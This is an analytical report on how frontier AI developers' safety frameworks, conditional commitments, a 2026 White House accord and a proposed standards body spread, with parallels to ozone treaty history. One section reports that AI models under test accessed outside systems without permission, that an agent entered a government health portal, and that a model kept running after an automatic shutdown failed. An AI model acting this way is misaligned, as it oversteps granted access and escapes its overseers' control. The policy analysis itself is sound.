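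In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause.

| Date | Developer | What the clause allows or requires | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening its rules in an extreme emergency | Consulting governments and, as far as possible, explaining the case publicly |
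| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if a rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent ones | Pressing the US government to act |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Making some safeguards depend on wide adoption | None as specific as the others' |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusting requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirming the change in risk, announcing the adjustment, adding no meaningful overall risk, and staying more protective |
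| February 2026 | Anthropic | Matching rivals' overall risk reduction if they all have strong safeguards | Strong evidence about every relevant rival |

Three leading developers wrote such clauses within about six months. Rivals may have copied a leader that lowered its standards, as followers do in the laboratory experiments. But the developers may also have all drawn on METR, then called ARC Evals, which had recommended this kind of flexibility in September 2023, when it first promoted responsible scaling policies.

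The case for such a clause depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards. Once a rival has released one, other developers' safeguards against that misuse prevent much less harm, though they still cost money and annoy legitimate users.

Safeguards against accidents, by contrast, still matter when rivals have dropped theirs. Suppose four developers would each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster if they dropped containment. The chance of at least one disaster is 10% if one developer drops it and about 34% if all four do. The second developer to drop it adds 9 percentage points, and the fourth adds about 7. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better reason to relax a filter on biological questions than to relax containment or monitoring.

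OpenAI's conditions would prevent the worst abuse if it applied them strictly, because it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's and announce the change. But if several developers used the same clause one after another, each might judge that its own adjustment added little to the existing danger, even though together the adjustments could add a great deal.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

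Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone could let less careful rivals set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

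Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", so its decision is evidence of what it expected rivals to do, not that they had taken advantage of a pause. Anthropic had bet more openly than any other company on a race to the top, but it now expected too little from its competitors to bind itself alone. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

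Anthropic cited its unclear thresholds, the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone, and the political climate. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and US federal policy had made little progress on safety.

GovAI reports that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Any promise to stop creates this incentive if the company that made the promise also judges when it applies. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem, but Anthropic instead removed the incentive by dropping the requirement to adopt the safeguards or pause.

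In the new policy, the gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is clearest for AI that could speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which aims to stop theft by states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development, and published reports, which are mainly commitments to make an effort rather than to achieve the outcome it recommends.

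Anthropic also raised the threshold for its strictest measures. According to GovAI, the old policy required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the weakening applies to future models.

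An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can drop this requirement once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The requirement therefore applies when restraint is easiest, because a developer far ahead can slow down without losing first place.

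Anthropic has committed to match or exceed its competitors' overall protection, and to delay its own work until it does, if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that their risks are contained. The commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make that argument, or if Anthropic lacks evidence about one of them. If Anthropic had four such competitors and an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence that each is safe, it would have enough evidence about all four only 24% of the time.

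Finally, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This closely resembles how developers had behaved since 2023, following one another when the burden was manageable and writing exceptions for when it wasn't.

Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict promises and could lower them if rivals fell short, but now it begins with more modest ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. In the worked example, a developer that makes its extra safety conditional gives its rival more reason to sign. The change may therefore have strengthened Anthropic's bargaining position, provided rivals believe it would tighten its safeguards if they tightened theirs.

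One of its recommendations also gives rivals a reason to agree to shared standards. Anthropic would base security requirements on the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside the regime wouldn't have to protect their model weights from each other. A broad agreement could therefore make security cheaper for its members, a saving no developer can achieve through its own spending.

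GovAI's reviewers at first disliked the change. They thought that under the old pledge, releasing a dangerous model would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, despite the exceptions, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Some now trust its newer promises less. That matters for negotiation because a rival has little reason to rely on a conditional commitment if it expects the other side to rewrite it.

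The reviewers became more positive after studying the details. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the company should admit this rather than leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company thinks it is justified in going ahead. If Anthropic argues that its models add little to the danger competitors pose, and relies on that argument, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

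GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said that its internal practices went beyond what the law required. This is mildly reassuring, but three months is too soon to tell whether other developers will follow the example.

### From company practice to law

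By then, much of the format was compulsory. California lawmakers had first tried to go further with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

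California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements as sufficient. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, is much closer to California's transparency rules.

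The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. It gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks, secure their models, and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable by criteria they set in advance. The code therefore keeps a version of the promise to stop, though the developer still makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

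The published framework, with its danger levels and matching safeguards, is the clearest example of a company practice becoming law. Employee protections have a partial precedent in Anthropic's 2023 promise to create an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy. Aviation and other industries used incident reporting before AI developers did.

Law has also influenced companies. GovAI points out that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly resembles what developers are expected to report under California's law and the EU code, and both sets of rules predate the first Risk Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its official framework under California's law and as the public summary that the EU code calls for.

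OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for their legal obligations and their voluntary promises. This limits how far a developer can retreat, because rewriting its voluntary policy doesn't change its legal duties. But if a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to include only promises it is confident it can keep. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.0015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, so lawsuits and bad publicity are probably larger deterrents.

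### Other explanations for the spread

Anthropic's example is one explanation for why so many developers adopted frameworks, and GovAI says that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Another is pressure from governments. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and recommended several practices, including "responsible capability scaling".

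In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic welcomed that recommendation, said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, and wrote that "this motivated" its own. It is unclear whether "this" means the government's request or Anthropic's wish for other developers to follow. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was writing a similar policy, five weeks after Anthropic's appeared and just before the summit. The timing fits imitation of Anthropic about as well as it fits government pressure.

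For the nine companies that published after Seoul, government pressure better explains the timing. They had a public deadline, and several published just before it. But Anthropic's example may have reached them partly through Seoul. Governments could ask for frameworks more easily once three leading developers had written them, and a company that objected would have had to explain why it couldn't do the same.

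The ideas also spread through people who moved between organisations. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of responsible scaling with ARC Evals. In 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, joined Anthropic. These connections may explain why the earliest frameworks resemble each other, but they are a weaker explanation for later ones at companies such as Amazon and the South Korean company Naver.

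No comparable group of developers went through these years without a first mover, so the dates can't show how many frameworks would have appeared anyway. In its policy, Anthropic credits ARC Evals with substantial advice and says the policy follows government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Other developers had access to the same idea and a summit was approaching, so another company might well have published a framework within months if Anthropic hadn't.

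## The negotiations that followed the security breaches of July 2026

Safety frameworks spread over more than two years, and too many things influenced their spread to isolate Anthropic's effect. The second half of 2026 is easier to follow because several developers had to respond to similar breaches at once, and most of their steps have exact dates. By the end of September, companies that had publicly disagreed about regulation had signed a common text.

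### The breaches and the first responses

AI models being tested at several laboratories accessed outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic has reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, adds that Google confirmed containment failures too. Some incidents became public only months later. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June.

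Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before any rival had promised to do the same. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, delayed its largest run until late August and added monitoring. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations, paused some training and strengthened its isolation.

These measures took weeks of research time and didn't end the problems. On 20 September an automatic shutdown failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns.

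Konrad and Thum worried that early investment leaves less to gain from an agreement. That doesn't seem to have happened here. A rival might have believed in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had already dealt with most of the shared danger, but the September disclosures made that hard to believe.

### From an employees' letter to embedded evaluators

The first joint step was the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which staff asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi listed Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company.

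In its endorsement, Anthropic cited research it had published a month earlier on AI systems that help build better ones. So at least part of the demand for a way to slow down predated the news of the breaches. The letter did not bind any company, but it showed managers that many of the researchers they compete to hire wanted the option of slowing down.

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed permanent access for outside evaluators at each laboratory, coordination among the laboratories on common safety standards, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic could carry out only the first by itself. It committed to that at once, and OpenAI soon did the same. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call to slow down, but their endorsements didn't oblige them to let evaluators in. Musk also proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release.

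The pledges took longer to carry out. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic within about a month of the essay. OpenAI had agreements with four outside organisations by November, roughly two months after its pledge.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI matched Anthropic's level of access for outside evaluators or mainly its announcement. METR has already assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The publicly described work of METR and Apollo Research at OpenAI concerns monitoring, which is a narrower subject, though OpenAI calls this work a first phase.

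### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with President Trump at the White House, and the leaders of six companies signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended without signing. All six companies are American, so the accord covers no Chinese developer.

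The outside audit is the closest of the accord's four layers to what Anthropic had just done alone. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has each company work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls operate as intended. The text doesn't mention permanent access or access comparable to an employee's, so a company could probably comply by having an auditor visit once a year. Pledges of outside assessment spread from two companies to six in 17 days, but in a weaker form.

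The accord also sets no consequences for breaches, as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) noted, and it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It places no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that the commitments don't appear to go much further than the ones frontier companies had already made. This is clearly true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but may be less true of signatories that had no outside evaluator. The newsletter suggested that the promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" might turn out to be the most important, because it might let competitors discuss safety with less fear of antitrust law.

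The accord had no deadlines for nine weeks, until members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its technical controls. Folha de Pernambuco's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* describes that announcement as a roadmap and timetable covering critical areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, according to Reuters, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

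The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, and according to the White House statement, standards for auditing also still need to be developed. An auditor hired in December can check whether a company follows its own rules, but not yet whether those rules are as strict as a competitor's. A rival would want to know that when deciding whether to keep its own commitments.

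### The proposed standards authority and the Paris text

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan that could fill this gap. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order to create it. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites a report in The Information that the draft stalled after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

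OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also accredit auditors, which could make audits comparable between companies.

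In late September, the working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which some members thought had too few resources for the job. The membership rules were also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models were likely to fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could later cover their models if those became capable enough.

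The model for the authority is FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The three AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight. A developer that disliked a new rule could leave unless customers, insurers or a law required membership.

The advisers' independence could be another difficulty. 李 reports that the working group's possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling. Some of the candidates hadn't been approached. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a body that accredits auditors would need firm rules on conflicts of interest if Barnes advised it. Few people have the necessary expertise and no ties to any laboratory or evaluator.

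It is unclear whether the authority had formally launched by early December. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. At the 3 December meeting, the accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. They would have had less reason to do that if the new authority had been ready.

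The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. Google and Meta did not sign it, though both had signed the White House text less than six weeks earlier.

The table sets out each step. Entries marked "judgement" rest on reasoning rather than published figures.

| Step | Who moved first | Cost to the first mover | Who followed, how soon and at what level | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
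| Pauses and stronger controls, July to August | Anthropic and OpenAI, at about the same time | Weeks of delayed training or testing; about 20% more computing for monitored work at OpenAI | No common level; each company chose its own measures | No agreement to join |
| Employees' letter, July | Individual staff | Little money; some risk to careers (judgement) | More than 1,200 signatories; Anthropic endorsed it | It bound no company |
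| Embedded evaluators, 12 September | Anthropic | Low in money; some exposure of secrets (judgement) | OpenAI pledged within days and had agreements by November, possibly with narrower access | Google, Meta and xAI have promised at least the accord's weaker outside audit |
| Standards authority, made public 15 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Mainly staff time so far (judgement) | Still a plan in late September | Meta and many open-model developers, at least in the first round |
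| White House Accord, 29 September | The White House and six companies together | Low for Anthropic and OpenAI; higher for companies without outside auditors (judgement) | All six signed the same day; deadlines came nine weeks later | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers |
| Paris text, 9 November | Ten companies together | Unknown | Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories | Google and Meta |

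### Example, shared shock, government pressure or fear of regulation

If Anthropic's example caused the other companies to act, they should have copied its particular practice soon after it moved. OpenAI did so with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with an employee's access, promising one within days of Anthropic. This arrangement is unusual for a company to accept, so it is unlikely that both companies arrived at the idea separately that week.

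Shared shock explains the August measures better. Both companies had just seen their own models take unauthorised actions, and each had reason to pause regardless of what the other did. But shock is a weaker explanation for the accord. Four of the signatories had confirmed containment failures, but xAI and Nvidia also signed, and neither was named in the reports of those failures.

Government pressure began before most of this. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 4 August, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate such models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A company that needs officials' goodwill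 to release its next model has a strong reason to accept an invitation to sign an agreement.

Google and Meta signed the Washington accord, which their own government sponsored, but not the Paris text in November. This also points to government pressure. If they had signed because they were alarmed by the breaches or impressed by Anthropic, they would have had much the same reasons to sign in Paris. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Paris text may have asked for more, or for things they disliked.

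AI developers also influenced the White House. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to review AI models. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. The industry had still been asking for outside assessors, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to them before the lunch. The White House then endorsed the idea.

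Anthropic's example may have influenced Meta and xAI through the government rather than directly. Something similar probably happened with safety frameworks, which a few companies wrote before many more were asked to at the Seoul summit. On this account, the accord might well have existed without Anthropic's commitment, because public alarm and an election were pushing the White House to act. But the accord would have been less likely to include a section on outside evaluators.

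The remaining explanation is that the companies feared regulation. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. This explanation fits Meta and Nvidia well, because their chief executives had opposed a new regulator and a voluntary accord was an easy way to make one seem less necessary. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for stricter rules in November, so it fits them badly.

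The worked example shows how much a possible law can widen the range of standards R will accept. Suppose L has committed to level 1.5. Without a possible law, R gets a payoff of 2 if the talks fail, so it will accept only a standard of 2. Now let p be the chance that failed talks lead to a compulsory level of 3, which would give R a payoff of 1.5. R's expected payoff from failure is then 2 − 0.5p, and it accepts any standard within √p of 2. It accepts 1.8 to 2.2 if the chance is 4%, and 1.5 to 2.5 if it is 25%.

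A small chance of a strict law can therefore undo much of the damage that L's early investment did to the talks, but only if R would dislike the law. If R expected a compulsory level of 2, it would get 2 whether the talks succeeded or failed, so it would feel no pressure.

Events in Australia suggest that such fears are reasonable. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate compulsory safety and security protections, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The plan includes security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents. A new regulator would enforce it with "significant penalties". On the same day the government released the recommendations of its review of the OpenAI incident and called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

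The protections would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, so Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to comply with a law that followed an accident at OpenAI. The announcement came too late to have influenced the accord, but in the next round of talks it gives companies a reason to care about how well the others contain their AI systems.

### What is in place and what is only promised

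By early December the developers had made many more promises than changes they could show to an outsider.

| Practice | In place | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | METR inside Anthropic; agreements with four organisations at OpenAI | An outside auditor at all six companies by 31 December |
| Controls on models | Real-time monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI | A roadmap from each signatory by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January |
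| Board oversight | Arrangements that differ by company | A committee meeting by 31 January, as an aim |
| Common rules for auditors | None | Work through the Frontier Model Forum, and perhaps the new authority |
| Limits on speed | None in common | None in the accord |

Almost everything in the middle column belongs to the two companies that invested first. If the other signatories meet the December deadline, outside audits will be the clearest gain beyond existing practice, because a company that has hired an auditor and told the White House about it will find it awkward to stop. The minimum standards due in January could matter more, but they won't change any company's safety level if each company only writes down what it already does.

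This is the main complaint of people who distrust self-regulation. MercoPress cited Kimberlee Weatherall, who teaches law in Sydney and found the accord "deeply unimpressive". She objected that companies can decide for themselves what safety means. It also cited Jeannie Paterson, from Melbourne, who feared that self-regulation might produce "only minimal safeguards". In the worked example, two developers that each pick their own level end up exactly where they would have been without talking, which supports the critics on that one point.

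Some people who know the industry also have doubts about the standards authority. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem. Others fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, particularly developers of open models who have no part in writing its standards. Both complaints could be right, because the authority could be too weak to restrain its founders and still set standards that are expensive for newcomers to meet.

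By contrast, Zuckerberg has argued that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. His argument has some merit, since a developer that contains its models protects its own weights and its customers' data, and Anthropic and OpenAI did pause without an agreement. But those incentives cover only the harm that a developer expects to suffer itself. They did not prevent the containment failures at four companies, including Meta, and they give a developer no reason to consider the burden that a law places on its rivals.

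Zuckerberg nevertheless signed the accord and called it "a start". His signature shows that a company can refuse to slow down and still accept a standard on safety practice. Meta probably would not have signed if negotiators had required both.

Governments disagree along similar lines. According to MercoPress, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the whole world to share one set of principles and standards when leaders met at the United Nations in September. Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI pre-emptively. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" days before he signed the accord. On 3 October, more than 60 popular online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

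The administration hasn't ruled out going further, and the accord allows for later laws. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, to advise on the federal government's role (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Its chair, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said the first meeting had also set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026).

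The 120 days end around 12 February, less than two weeks after the minimum standards are due. This gives the signatories a reason to take the January deadline seriously, since standards that seemed to lack substance would strengthen the case for a law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described the accord as nonbinding after the December meeting, and no official has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

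Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by the first week of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model's release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

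The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had been the only developer to commit to embedded evaluators of any kind. The bill's evaluators would work for the government, so a company couldn't choose them or decide alone what they could publish.

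It is also the first bill to take up what the employees asked for in July. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources the company puts into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, developers would have until the second half of 2028 to comply with most of it.

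## How first movers shaped the rules on ozone and gene synthesis

Anthropic and OpenAI will negotiate the accord's minimum standards after paying for much of what those standards might require. American chemical companies were in a similar position in the 1980s, when governments bargained over gases that damage the ozone layer. So were some makers of custom DNA in 2009, when their industry wrote a security standard. In both cases the reluctant firms eventually accepted a strict rule, but only partly because of the first movers' example.

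### A ban that bound only some producers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Emissions from any country thin the ozone layer worldwide, so each country had a reason to leave the cuts to others.

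American companies began to give up CFCs before the law required it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, putting at risk up to a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to the OECD. Canada, Norway and Sweden did the same, according to lecture slides from TU Delft (2010).

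European governments rejected this approach, and companies such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market. The Americans also had more factory capacity than they could use, so they couldn't raise their prices in real terms for over a decade. European producers shared the benefit of lower American emissions and kept their own customers.

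The environmental gain didn't last either. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the CFCs that American spray cans no longer used.

### Each side proposed what it had already done

In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland suggested a worldwide ban on non-essential CFC sprays. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay, they argued that their own experience had shown the alternatives to be technically and economically feasible. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it had adopted for itself in 1980. Both ideas had some international backing, since in 1980 the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had also recommended large cuts in the use of the two main CFCs and no increase in the capacity to make them.

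A hypothetical example shows why neither side liked the other's proposal. Suppose an American and a European producer each sell 100 units a year. The American has already given up its spray-can sales, while the European sells 40 of its units for spray cans and has factories that could make 150 units a year. Under a spray-can ban, the European would lose 40 units of sales and the American would lose none. Under a capacity cap, neither would lose sales, and the European could still grow by half.

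By 1983 the American ban had been working for five years, but the Europeans still refused to copy it. Benedick (2005) wrote in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that European industry wanted to protect its market dominance and put off the cost of switching for as long as possible, so the Europeans probably didn't doubt that the ban worked. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he recalled finding an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Governments signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985 without agreeing on any limits.

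### Why DuPont came to support limits

In 1975, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also looked for substitutes, and by the late 1970s its scientists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to sell. In the early 1980s, new reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the estimate of expected ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes.

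A scientific discovery and a lawsuit revived the issue. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring, which no model had predicted. Meanwhile, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act on its own 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. The settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* claims that the settlement gave the group leverage, because the administration knew that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs.

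In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls, and DuPont announced its support immediately after.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also expected to make money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and making them required chemical engineering and capital that few competitors had. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments closing the CFC market. The gas made up only a small part of a refrigerator's price, which limited resistance from the companies that used it.

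European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and they would accept only limits that left room for some growth. An AI developer that argues for a rule it can already meet could face similar suspicion and resistance.

The aerosol ban therefore influenced the talks mainly through American industry. American companies had lost sales under a rule that bound only them, so they wanted the next rule to bind their competitors too. DuPont's support for the treaty depended partly on assurances from American officials that no provision would favour the Europeans. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, cites the head of UNEP as saying the real difficulty in the negotiations was who would gain an advantage over whom.

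The final bargaining in Montreal in September 1987 was mainly between the United States and the European Community. An American negotiator recalled in an oral history published by ADST that the control article had two blanks, the size of the cut and the year. The Montreal Protocol set a 50% reduction by the end of the century. American regulators and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

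In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its vice-presidents had argued that other producers would announce first if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. Amodei hopes for this kind of rivalry. Maxwell and Briscoe consider industry's position critical to the 1990 agreement in London to end production by 2000, so DuPont's move probably helped raise the shared standard. But the treaty already bound DuPont's rivals, and an ICI manager said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would disappear.

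### Whether the substitutes or the rules came first

One reading of this history is that governments could agree only because industry had a replacement for CFCs. Companies conceded in 1986 that they could develop substitutes within about five years, which made a phase-out much easier to defend. If that reading is right, governments should wait for a leading firm to solve the technical problem before setting a standard.

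Benedick takes nearly the opposite view. He points out that the treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and argues that the certainty of a shrinking CFC market made research into alternatives profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T worked with a small Florida company on a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards. Solutions arrived sooner and cost much less than forecasters had expected.

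DuPont's research spending supports Benedick on the main point. The company looked for substitutes while regulation seemed likely, stopped when the threat faded, and resumed when it returned. DuPont attributed the pause to the market rather than company policy, but an expensive substitute had a market only if governments restricted the cheap original. Puller reports that DuPont eventually invested more than $400 million in replacements.

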